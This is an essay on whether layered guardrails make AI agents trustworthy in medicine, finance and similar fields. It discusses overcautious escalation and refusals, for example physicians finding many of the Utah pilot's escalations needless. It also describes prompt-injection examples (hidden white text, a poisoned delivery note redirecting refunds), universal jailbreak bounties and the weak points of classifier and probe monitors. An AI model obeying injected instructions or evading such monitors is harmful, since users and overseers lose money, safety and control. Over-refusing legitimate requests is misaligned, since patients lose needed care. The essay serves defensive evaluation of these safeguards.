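# Do guardrails make AI agents trustworthy in high-risk domains?

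## What guardrails do, and what "trustworthy" and "high-risk" mean

A guardrail is a check outside the main model of an AI agent. It examines what goes into the model, what comes out of it, or what the agent is about to do, and it can stop or change any of these. Developers add guardrails because the large language models (LLMs) that agents rely on make mistakes and can be manipulated by users and outsiders. Many designers now claim that several guardrails together make an agent safe and explainable enough for medicine, finance and other fields where an error can do serious harm. Testing that claim requires some knowledge of how guardrails work, and definitions of "trustworthy" and "high-risk" that are more precise than their everyday meanings.

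Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), defines agentic AI as a system that has lasting objectives, perceives its environment, plans over several steps, acts on outside systems through tools and adapts to the results. Each tool call is a request to run a program or service that reads or changes something outside the conversation, such as a patient database or a payment system. A wrong tool call can do harm before anyone has read anything, whereas a chatbot's wrong sentence does harm only if somebody believes it.

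### One request through a guarded agent

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic's agent that she has four blood-pressure tablets left and would like another 90 days' supply. The US state of Utah has let an AI system from the company Doctronic handle requests like this since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. By October the state's experiment had grown to pilots by four companies, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

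A guardrail that finds a problem can block the material, rewrite it, send it back to the model for another attempt, or escalate the case to a human. Blocking is the usual default, but it is not always the safe choice. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) gives the example of an agent that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car that is speeding toward an obstacle. For the patient with four tablets left, a refusal with no follow-up means a gap in treatment.

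Her message goes first to the input check, which receives her text and usually little else, so it can't verify whether she has a prescription. It can delete her insurance number before the main model processes the message, block a request for her neighbour's records, or escalate to a nurse if she mentions chest pain. The model hasn't answered yet, so there is nothing to regenerate, but the agent can ask her to rephrase. Designers also try to catch jailbreaks here. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce something its safeguards forbid, for instance by posing as a pharmacist who is "testing the system" and needs it to approve an opioid.

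The agent then fetches documents: her medication list, her last laboratory results, the clinic's renewal protocol, perhaps a letter from a pharmacy. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a reference design for agents, gives the check on retrieved documents two options, refusing the data or modifying it. In the clinic, the check would drop the letter or cut a passage from it. A designer could also have the check trigger a new search, or escalate when two records give different doses.

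The special danger at this point is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. For example, the pharmacy's letter might contain a line of white text instructing the agent to change the delivery address. The attack requires no action from the patient. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that meant a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

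Now the main model generates a plan and a draft reply. During this step, safety training restrains the model, and no guardrail operates. In safety training, the developer uses examples and feedback to teach the model to decline dangerous requests. This changes the model's own tendencies, which the clinic cannot easily inspect or adjust. A guardrail is a separate component that the clinic can replace or tighten without changing the model.

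Some designs check the plan before any tool runs. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes TRIAD, in which a smaller guardrail model reviews the plan and returns one of three decisions. If the decision is "update", the guardrail's written feedback goes into the agent's context, and the agent must revise the plan before it can call a tool. This is the most developed form of sending output back for regeneration. TRIAD slows the agent, because every check requires running the guardrail model and every revision requires running the agent again.

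The output check receives the draft reply to the patient and, in more careful designs, the documents it was based on. Without those documents, the check can catch an insulting tone or an absurd dose, but it cannot verify a statement like "your last potassium result was normal." It can use all four responses: adding a line about side effects, returning the draft with a note on what to fix, withholding it, or passing it to a nurse.

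The check on the proposed action receives the tool call, which consists of a drug, a dose, a number of days and a patient's identity. Because these are fields rather than prose, ordinary code can test whether the drug is on the clinic's list and whether the dose matches the last prescription. Lu and colleagues suggest lists of permitted and prohibited actions for this purpose, and the Utah pilot has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. The check can refuse the call, cut a 90-day supply to 30 days, return the call to the model with a reason, or escalate because a blood test is overdue. It needs to be separate from the output check because a harmless reply can accompany a tool call for the wrong drug.

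The last guardrail is human approval, which makes escalation a standing rule. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a licensed practitioner authorises every request in the first phase of the pilot, and the company plans to review a 10% sample in the second phase and a random selection in the third. A human reviewer can do everything software can, and can also telephone the patient. But the reviewer often works from what the agent has collected, so a symptom the agent never asked about will be missing from the file.

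All the guardrails around one agent together form its stack, and each of them is a layer.

### Rules, learned judgement, and a working example

The checks in the clinic are built in two ways. A rule-based guardrail applies explicit conditions written in code and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A learned guardrail uses a trained model to reach its verdict. That model may be a classifier, which sorts text into categories, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to judge an input, answer or action. Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned to flag risky content in prompts and answers, is a well-known example.

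A rule against controlled substances applies however moving the message is. But it can't detect that "I go a bit grey when I stand up" may describe a side effect of the drug. For that, the clinic needs something that can handle wording nobody foresaw, and that flexibility also lets an attacker look for wording that gets past it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues for rules, which it calls "symbolic" guardrails as opposed to "neural" ones, but acknowledges that some requirements still depend on a model's judgement.

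GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about its published guidance, uses both kinds, and its developers have documented them in unusual detail. It takes no actions for its users, so it is not an agent in the full sense and doesn't need an action check. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the rule-based part. Code searches each question for patterns that look like phone numbers, email addresses or card numbers (for example, sixteen digits in a row). If it finds a match, the system rejects the question and informs the user.

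The learned part consists of further calls to an LLM. According to the developers' manual, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, one call checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt and returns a pass or a fail. Another compares the finished answer with a numbered list of prohibitions, which cover things such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. It returns "False" if the answer is acceptable, or "True" with the numbers of the guardrails that the answer triggered. A developer who wants to know the reason has to put the prompt into a separate workbench and ask for it.

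The developers added this output check only after a red team (testers who deliberately attack a system) exposed problems in 2024 that the developers did not believe better prompting could fix. *Output guardrails* (2024), their decision record, compares two options. A separate LLM call for each prohibition would be more transparent and flexible, but slower and more expensive. A single call covering all of them would be cheaper, but might fail because the prompt was so complex. They chose the single call because a pilot deadline was approaching. They planned to monitor for good answers blocked by mistake, and considered letting some bad answers through acceptable in a closed pilot.

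The pilot is no longer closed. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced in May that access would widen to all users of the GOV.UK app, while acknowledging that no LLM application is "completely foolproof". Outside testers had praised the system's resilience but warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. In the version that DSIT documented in October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the questions, wrote the answers and judged them. A judge may overlook the same things as a writer built on the same model, which is one way that layers of guardrails could fail together.

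### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of the cases it should stop that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it stops or flags. The invented counts below describe 1,000 requests to the clinic's agent.

| | Guardrail stops | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have been stopped | 90 | 10 | 100 |
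| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even so, a third of the stopped requests (45 of 135) were harmless. This share depends heavily on how common real problems are. If only 10 requests in 1,000 should be stopped, the same guardrail will stop about 9 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so most of the alarms that staff handle will be false.

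Published figures seldom come in this form. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious, but a false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that were escalated. If the physicians were right every time, the system needlessly escalated about 9 of every 100 cases and correctly cleared about 66, a false alarm rate of around 12%.

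The miss rate is harder to estimate. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% the first reviewer wanted more information. If the system should have escalated all of those, it missed 6 or 7 of the roughly 26 cases that needed escalation, or about a quarter. But Fierce Healthcare adds that a second physician often sided with the system, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Counting only the remaining 3% as misses lowers the miss rate to about a tenth. These are rough estimates from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but they show that 91% agreement is compatible with a miss rate of 10% or 25%, depending on whose judgment is treated as correct.

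### Trustworthiness, and trust

Low error rates would not be enough to make an agent trustworthy on the most widely used official account. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its risk management framework, which it is now revising. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
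- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It uses the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), under which a system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Evidence that a model answers medical questions well therefore does not validate it as an agent that renews prescriptions. A system is safe, also following ISO, if under defined conditions it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. A secure system protects its data and functions from unauthorised access and use, and prompt injection is a direct attack on this protection. Explainability concerns how the system reached a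 decision, and interpretability concerns what the decision means for the person who has to use it.

These properties can conflict, and NIST warns that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". An input check that removes personal details improves privacy, but it may also remove the one detail that would have shown a renewal to be unsafe. Guardrails may be unable to provide accountability at all, because a filter does not change who is liable for a mistake. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a commentary on the Utah pilot, which points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system.

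Being trusted is different from deserving trust. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use of the service was "off the charts". Repeat use is good evidence that patients trust the service but very weak evidence that they should, since a patient whose renewal went through smoothly can't know whether a physician would have asked for a blood test first. The Stanford summary, from March 2026, found little pre-launch evidence of performance and no plans for independent evaluation after the launch. The state has since published early results and begun an independent review, and these can show whether the trust is deserved. Guardrails can affect trust and trustworthiness separately. For example, Qi and colleagues warn that displaying explanations may inflate users' trust if the explanations do not reflect how the system decided.

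### What makes a domain high-risk

A domain is high-risk when an ordinary mistake can cause someone to lose their health, savings, livelihood or liberty, especially if the mistake is hard to notice in time or to undo. A shop's agent that lets through one in ten bad answers will annoy customers, but the same miss rate at a clinic may put patients in hospital.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the best-known official list of high-risk uses. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do, or if it has a listed use in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring, the pricing of life and health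 insurance, and emergency triage. Classification as high-risk brings legal duties. The list is based on use rather than technology, so the same model can be high-risk in a bank's lending department but not in its marketing department. The list doesn't include every field where errors do serious harm. For example, it omits investment advice.

People can disagree about the risk of a task even when they agree about the domain. Utah's AI office describes prescription renewals as routine and guideline-based. TechTarget reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board asked in April 2026 for the pilot to be suspended. The board replied in effect that no renewal is routine, because a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and any new drug interactions each time. If the board is right, the guardrails in the clinic have to include some of these checks, which are part of a doctor's job.

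### The claim as a chain

The claim that guardrails make agents trustworthy in such domains has four links:

1. Guardrails catch most harmful outputs and actions.
2. The layers of a stack make up for each other's misses.
3. People can get an explanation of what the guardrails decided.
4. Therefore the agent deserves trust.

The first link concerns miss rates, and the second concerns whether different layers miss different cases. The third is less secure than it sounds, even in work that recommends guardrails. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) credits guardrails with improving robustness and safety but lists "lack of explainability" among their drawbacks. The step to the conclusion needs a separate argument because NIST's list includes properties, such as fairness, that the first three links don't cover.

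Defenders of layered guardrails hold that enough varied layers can reduce the remaining risk to a level that a hospital or bank may reasonably accept. Defenders of enforceable rules would rely mainly on guardrails written in code, and would use learned ones only for what nobody can express as a rule. Sceptics hold that guardrails alone can't make an agent trustworthy, because trust has to rest on evidence about the whole system, including the model and the people who answer for its errors.

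## The case for layered guardrails

Defenders of layered guardrails concede that every check lets something through. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), which deals with agents that handle digital money, states that "no single security measure is sufficient." Its design uses several checks to prevent bad payments. The first screens the agent's inputs. If a malicious input gets past that, constraints on the agent's reasoning may still prevent a harmful plan. Before any money moves, code checks the transaction against a spending limit and an approved list, and simulates it to see whether the outcome matches what the agent intended.

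The same reasoning applies to the clinic's agent. Suppose a forged letter that doubles the patient's dose gets past the check on retrieved documents. The letter can do harm only if it also misleads the main model and the resulting tool call passes a check that compares the dose with her last prescription.

Engineers in other fields have layered safeguards for decades. A nuclear power station keeps its radioactive material behind metal cladding, a steel vessel and a containment building, so that a single breach doesn't expose the public. The psychologist James Reason compared such defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply his comparison to the safeguards of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Layering helps only if different guardrails miss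 different things, and whether they do has to be tested.

Designers differ in how hard they work to make guardrail layers independent. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends a monitor that observes the robot through channels separate from its main control software, and an intervention layer that the robot cannot bypass. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) presents its output check as a last chance to block a bad response after an attack has influenced the agent. But it uses the same language model for both its input and output checks because that is simpler to deploy, so it has the same risk of shared blind spots as GOV.UK Chat.

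Updating a separate guardrail avoids retraining the main model, which is slow and may change its behaviour in unintended ways. Anthropic's classifiers take their definition of forbidden content from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited categories. To cover a new threat, the developers edit the list, generate new examples from it and retrain only the classifiers.

Guardrails can also leave a record. Lu and colleagues' reference design includes a "black box recorder" that stores what happened while the agent ran so that outsiders can examine it. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) goes further by logging each version of each policy, so an auditor can tell which rule was in force on a given day, and attaching a cryptographic signature to every tool call to expose later tampering. If somebody questions a diagnosis, the hospital's compliance officers could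 then reconstruct which records the agent opened and which policies applied.

### How far its holders go

Companies that sell AI services differ in how much they claim for guardrails. IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* compares them to the barriers along a highway and says they help agents "deliver trustworthy outputs". Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more careful. Its *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* says guardrails lower the risk of bad responses and describes them as "part of the solution". It tells customers to decide in advance what happens when a guardrail is triggered, and it recommends trained human reviewers for the most critical responses because human review gives "the greatest confidence". AWS sells guardrails, so it has no commercial reason to understate what they can do.

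The robotics paper argues only that guardrails are necessary, so a robot that has them may still be unsafe. Khan and colleagues at IBM propose layers that include, besides software, clinicians who approve any change of treatment, named people who answer for each part of the system, and a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the agent is acceptably safe for its stated use). They plan to validate an agent by running 50 to 100 test scenarios against it, but they report no results.

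Few medical agents have close to a full set of guardrails. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) reviewed 49 papers on healthcare agents and gave 3 of them full marks for safety guardrails and resistance to attack, 14 partial marks, and 32 none. It recommends adding layered guardrails and testing agents on attacks and hazards that their designers have not seen before.

### Agents presented as trustworthy

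Some recent papers present a working agent as trustworthy and cite its layered guardrails as evidence, but their measurements usually cover less than "trustworthy" implies.

*ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes a memory system for "trustworthy AI agents" with six layers of guardrails. Checks that take little compute, such as fixed rules, run first, and an LLM judges the case only if needed. The paper's example of the danger is a medical assistant that recalls a contradictory drug interaction. As evidence, it reports more than 2,200 software tests, which confirm that the subsystems work as designed. Such tests can show that a filter runs when it should, but they don't measure how often it misses dangerous drug advice.

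In *Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis*, Campos, Martins and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring what a user would care about. Their agent analyses why health insurers refuse claims, and a compliance layer removes personal details and reviews each report before release. They traced 98% of the reported figures to the agent's tools or documents and validated 214 of 216 policy citations, and the system removed all 280 sensitive identifiers they had identified. The claims were synthetic and the insurers' policies were fictional.

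A figure that passes the traceability test may still be wrong, because it only has to match what a tool returned. One of the tools predicts whether the insurer will deny a claim. On held-out data, it missed about a quarter of the denials, and about a fifth of the denials it predicted did not happen.

*SkinAgent AI* (2026), which describes an agent for skincare advice, is more explicit about uncertainty. None of 45 safety probes produced an unsafe answer, a diagnosis, a prescription or a dose. The paper adds that the true failure rate could be as high as 6.44%, since a system with that rate would pass all 45 probes about one time in twenty. It also compared two versions of the agent on the same 60 cases and found that extra control layers did not improve every outcome.

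### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The best evidence for layered guardrails comes from Anthropic's work on a different problem, which is stopping its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It particularly worries about universal jailbreaks, each a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. An untrained person would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to make such a weapon, and a universal jailbreak would provide them.

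The 2025 system put two classifiers around the main model. The input classifier examined the user's message. The output classifier scored the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one) as the model produced it, and stopped the answer if the score crossed a threshold. Both classifiers were language models that Anthropic had trained on synthetic examples, which another model generated from the constitution and then translated, paraphrased and disguised. The training also included harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

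Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to obtain answers to ten prohibited questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent over 3,000 hours trying. No reported jailbreak produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. One seemed to succeed, but the classifier had correctly flagged the text and an error in the surrounding software had let some of it through. Layered guardrails can therefore fail because of the software connecting them, even when each layer classifies the text correctly.

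The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. However, the thousands of hours people spent attacking the prototype did not test this later version, which was evaluated with automated attacks.

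### The system of January 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that further testing exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Some harmful answers appear harmless when a classifier checks them without the question. The new system makes three changes.

The first is an exchange classifier, which assesses the prompt, then keeps assessing the question and answer together as the model writes. This made the system harder to defeat, but it needed about 50% more compute than the previous design.

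To reduce computation, the developers split the work into two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and automatically sends suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges on weak evidence because a flag adds some computation but doesn't cause a refusal. In the first version of this system, the second stage had to examine only about 10% of traffic.

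In the Swiss cheese picture, any layer can block, so a second layer catches some of what the first one misses. In the cascade, the second stage receives only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, and the developers set it so that it flagged the vast majority of their internal attack examples.

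The third change replaces the first-stage classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

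Training a probe is awkward because harmful answers often begin harmlessly. The label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange as it unfolds. The developers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a refusal. They also focused training on the passages where the probe was most confident of harm.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a second classifier. The verdict on those depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. On a set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, combining a probe with a classifier worked much better than combining two classifiers. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other. This supports the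 idea that different kinds of layers catch attacks the others miss, although the developers chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to compare the pairs.

Human attackers then tried to defeat each version by finding a single method that worked on eight prohibited questions, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, as graded by LLMs.

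| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic | Compute overhead (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

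The paper gives the attackers' total time only for the final system, an estimated 1,736 hours. The one serious attack on that system took 30 hours to find and did not get answers to all eight questions. Four attacks on the two separate classifiers got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight, after 100 hours.

The reduction in compute is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. At the oldest design's rate, the final system's 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final system's advantage over the two-stage cascade could easily be chance. Pooling the three newer versions gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against 13 in 695,000, which is better evidence that assessing question and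 answer together helps. The test conditions also differed, since the versions guarded different Claude models and the later campaigns used some new questions and gave attackers more help.

The refusal figures also call for caution. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% from 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% when Anthropic reran it, and two of the intermediate versions refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of "shadow" deployment, in which the classifiers ran on real traffic alongside the live service.

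A footnote to the paper matters more than any of the rates because it shows the limits of bounty programmes. Participants in the programme found no attack that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. So a clean result from a bounty programme shows only that its participants failed, and more capable attackers may succeed. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". This also applies to the final system, whose clean result comes from the same kind of programme.

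Even at face value, these results cover only part of what a clinic or a bank needs. The classifiers look for one narrow class of content that Anthropic can describe in advance and almost no honest user wants. A wrong dose of an ordinary blood-pressure drug falls into no forbidden category, and a classifier could not detect it without the patient's history. The red-teamers were trying to extract information from a chatbot, so the tests did not measure whether an agent's advice is correct or its tool calls appropriate. The evidence also comes from the developer, Anthropic, which employs every author of the 2026 paper, designed the tests and paid the attackers.

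### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

For agents that act, defenders of guardrails can also point to *From Refusal to Recovery* (October 2025), which borrows from control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots. Engineers in that field use "safety filters", which let a machine follow its own plan until the plan would make an accident unavoidable, then substitute a safer action.

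The method begins with a margin, written ℓ, that measures the distance from failure. For a car it might be the number of metres to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent the money left in the budget. A negative margin means that failure has happened. The value of a situation z is then

V(z) = max over π ( min over t of ℓ(sₜ) )

where π is a way of acting from now on and sₜ is the state of the world at time t. In words, V is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it does its very best to stay safe. A car three metres from a wall has a positive margin, but if it is going too fast to turn or stop, V is already negative. The guardrail estimates this quantity for each action the agent proposes. If safety would still be possible afterwards, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the guardrail replaces it with the action that scores best.

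The researchers trained ReGuard, a small language model, to do this using simulated outcomes, such as crashes, instead of human labels for "safe" and "unsafe" text. They tested it in three simulated settings.

In the first test, ReGuard steered a car past obstacles using only a text description of the scene. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A reference version with full knowledge of the simulated world reached the goal safely in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, did so in 39.5%. But ReGuard was overconfident about its own ability to recover, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its recovery would fail. The researchers also used it to shield other driving models and compared it with a version of Llama Guard that they had retrained for the task. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever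 it refused, whereas a real car would keep moving.

The shopping test required an agent to get a basket under $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from 7 of 8 starting baskets, and the model it was built on succeeded from 5. GPT-4o, a much larger general model with no special training, also succeeded from 7. Eight baskets are too few to rank the three systems, but the tie suggests that a capable model may not need this guardrail for simple tasks.

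The third setting is the closest to professional advice. The guardrail could not control the car and could only try to persuade a simulated driver, played by another language model. When it gave advice only at dangerous moments, the driver's failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs. With a driver who followed only urgent warnings, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The researchers had given the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so the results measure how well it phrased good advice, not whether it could work out what to advise.

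The approach depends on a simulator that reliably detects failures. Such simulators exist for driving, but nobody can train a guardrail by letting thousands of real prescription renewals fail, and a simulated patient is only as good as the medical knowledge built into it. The guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, while a clinic's definition may vary from patient to patient. Not everyone accepts that looking ahead reliably helps, as the title of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) shows.

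A guardrail can also return a bad action to the agent with a reason and let it try again. TRIAD uses this approach, which requires no simulator. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested it among other options in 6,400 runs, covering four models, 400 scenarios and four conditions. Agents completed 71.3% of their tasks with a check before each action plus feedback, compared with 70.2% without guardrails, so the added safety layer did not make them less useful. In 31 cases an agent revised its plan after feedback, and it never switched to a different unsafe tool call, but with so few cases the true rate could still be several per cent. No strategy was best for all four models. The guardrails had the most trouble in system administration and in work on files and databases, where unguarded agents were most dangerous.

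## The case for enforceable rules over learned filters

Attackers found one serious hole in Anthropic's final classifier system in 198,000 queries. Defenders of enforceable rules think even a rate this low is the wrong kind of assurance for an agent that can move money or order drugs, because it describes how the guardrail usually behaves and an attacker needs only one failure. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a risk-averse business should ask whether it can rule out certain actions entirely. It should use ordinary code to block the actions it can rule out, and learned guardrails for the rest.

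On this view, the main model may propose any action. It may misread the policy or follow a hidden instruction, but a forbidden action still won't happen if the code that executes tool calls blocks it.

### A refund rule, worked through

Suppose a shop's written policy is that its agent may pay refunds only to a verified customer, up to $200 and once per order. The refund tool takes three arguments: the order, the amount, and the card or account to pay. A programmer might translate the policy like this:

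```
allow refund(order, amount, pay_to) only if
    the person in this session has logged in
    and order.customer = the logged-in person
    and 0 < amount <= the smaller of order.total and $200
    and the ledger shows no refund for this order, finished or pending
otherwise refuse, and return the condition that failed
```

The facts come from the login system, the order database and the payments ledger. Nothing that anyone writes in the conversation counts as evidence.

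A logged-in customer asks for a refund on a $60 kettle, and the model calls refund(order 5531, $60, her card). All four conditions hold, so the code records the refund as pending and then pays it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also reserves an action in this way before a tool runs. Without the pending record, an agent that got no reply from the payment system might try again and pay twice.

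Suppose that, before any refund, she had written that the manager had approved $450 for the kettle. If the model responds by calling refund(order 5531, $450, her card), the code rejects the call because the amount exceeds both the order total and the limit. Her message isn't an input to the code, so a more persuasive one wouldn't change the result.

The rule can also allow a fraudulent refund. Suppose the agent reads a delivery note containing a hidden instruction to send refunds to a certain gift card. The model calls refund(order 5531, $60, gift card) while the real customer is logged in. Every condition holds, so the attacker gets the money. The written policy restricts whom the agent may pay, but the code checks only who is asking, not `pay_to`. One more line requiring the original payment method would prevent this, but someone has to notice the omission before an attacker does. The retail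 rules of Sankar and colleagues would refuse a similar call because the card isn't on the customer's account and she hasn't confirmed the transaction.

An extra line in the check would not help if a customer asks whether she can keep using a kettle with a scorched plug and the agent says yes. The check runs only on tool calls, so it would not catch a written answer.

### Guarantees and measured rates

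Testing a learned guardrail gives an estimate of how often it misses dangerous cases. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 dangerous cases in a row without a miss, and the result applies only to cases like those. An enforceable rule can guarantee that the system will never execute a forbidden call, whatever the model or an attacker writes, provided certain assumptions hold.

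Sankar and colleagues give the decision in a form that suits many such systems:

call allowed ⇔ (some permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ended in an error)

The system refuses a call if data is missing or garbled. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and the code has been proved to allow a call only if the policy's formal meaning allows it. In tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents executed none.

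*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) names two assumptions behind a guarantee of this kind: every relevant action passes through the check, and the facts the check uses are true.

Either assumption can fail. An agent that can run shell commands can start other programs, which a check on tool calls doesn't detect. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces rules in the operating system, where those programs are visible. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, warns that agents that operate a screen as a person would can bypass the access controls that services build into their programming interfaces. South also notes that an agent's actions often can't be distinguished from its user's. If a customer's AI assistant logs in with her password, the shop's rule can't verify that she wanted the refund.

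The guarantee also covers only the policy as written in code, so a rule with a gap fails the same way every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), another rule-based system, states that "determinism is not the same as correctness."

Translation mistakes are a particular risk when an LLM turns a written policy into rules, which many projects now do to save labour. *NOMOS* (2026) treats such rules as untrusted and runs automatic checks on them before use. Without one of these checks, attacks succeeded in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of attempts in three groups of tasks. Incomplete policies also let attacks through. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated an agent whose model an attacker fully controls, and 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement, 4 of them because the policy lacked a necessary rule.

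### How much of a policy can become rules

The April 2026 Carnegie Mellon study is the most thorough attempt to find out how much rules can do. Its researchers reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard test sets) for agent security and safety, which they found by searching papers from January 2022 to March 2026. Of these, 49 give the agent no safety policy at all. Another 19 state only goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining what counts as unsafe. Only 7 state requirements that an outsider could check against the agent's actions, and 5 were too unclear to classify. One benchmark expects the agent to refuse to forge a passport, although the agent's instructions don't put safety above the user's wishes.

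Most benchmarks can't show whether rules work, because they contain nothing definite to enforce. The five that state general rules for an agent all concern specialised agents, such as one that handles airline bookings. These agents have narrow jobs and few tools, so it is feasible to list what they must not do.

The researchers then took three benchmarks and asked which requirements code could enforce. The answer was 93 of 126, or 74%:

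- 42 of 51 for customer service (τ²-bench)
- 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant (CAR-bench)
- 34 of 57 for an assistant that works with medical records (MedAgentBench)

Simple checks, such as comparing a call's arguments with the database, were enough for 88 of the 93.

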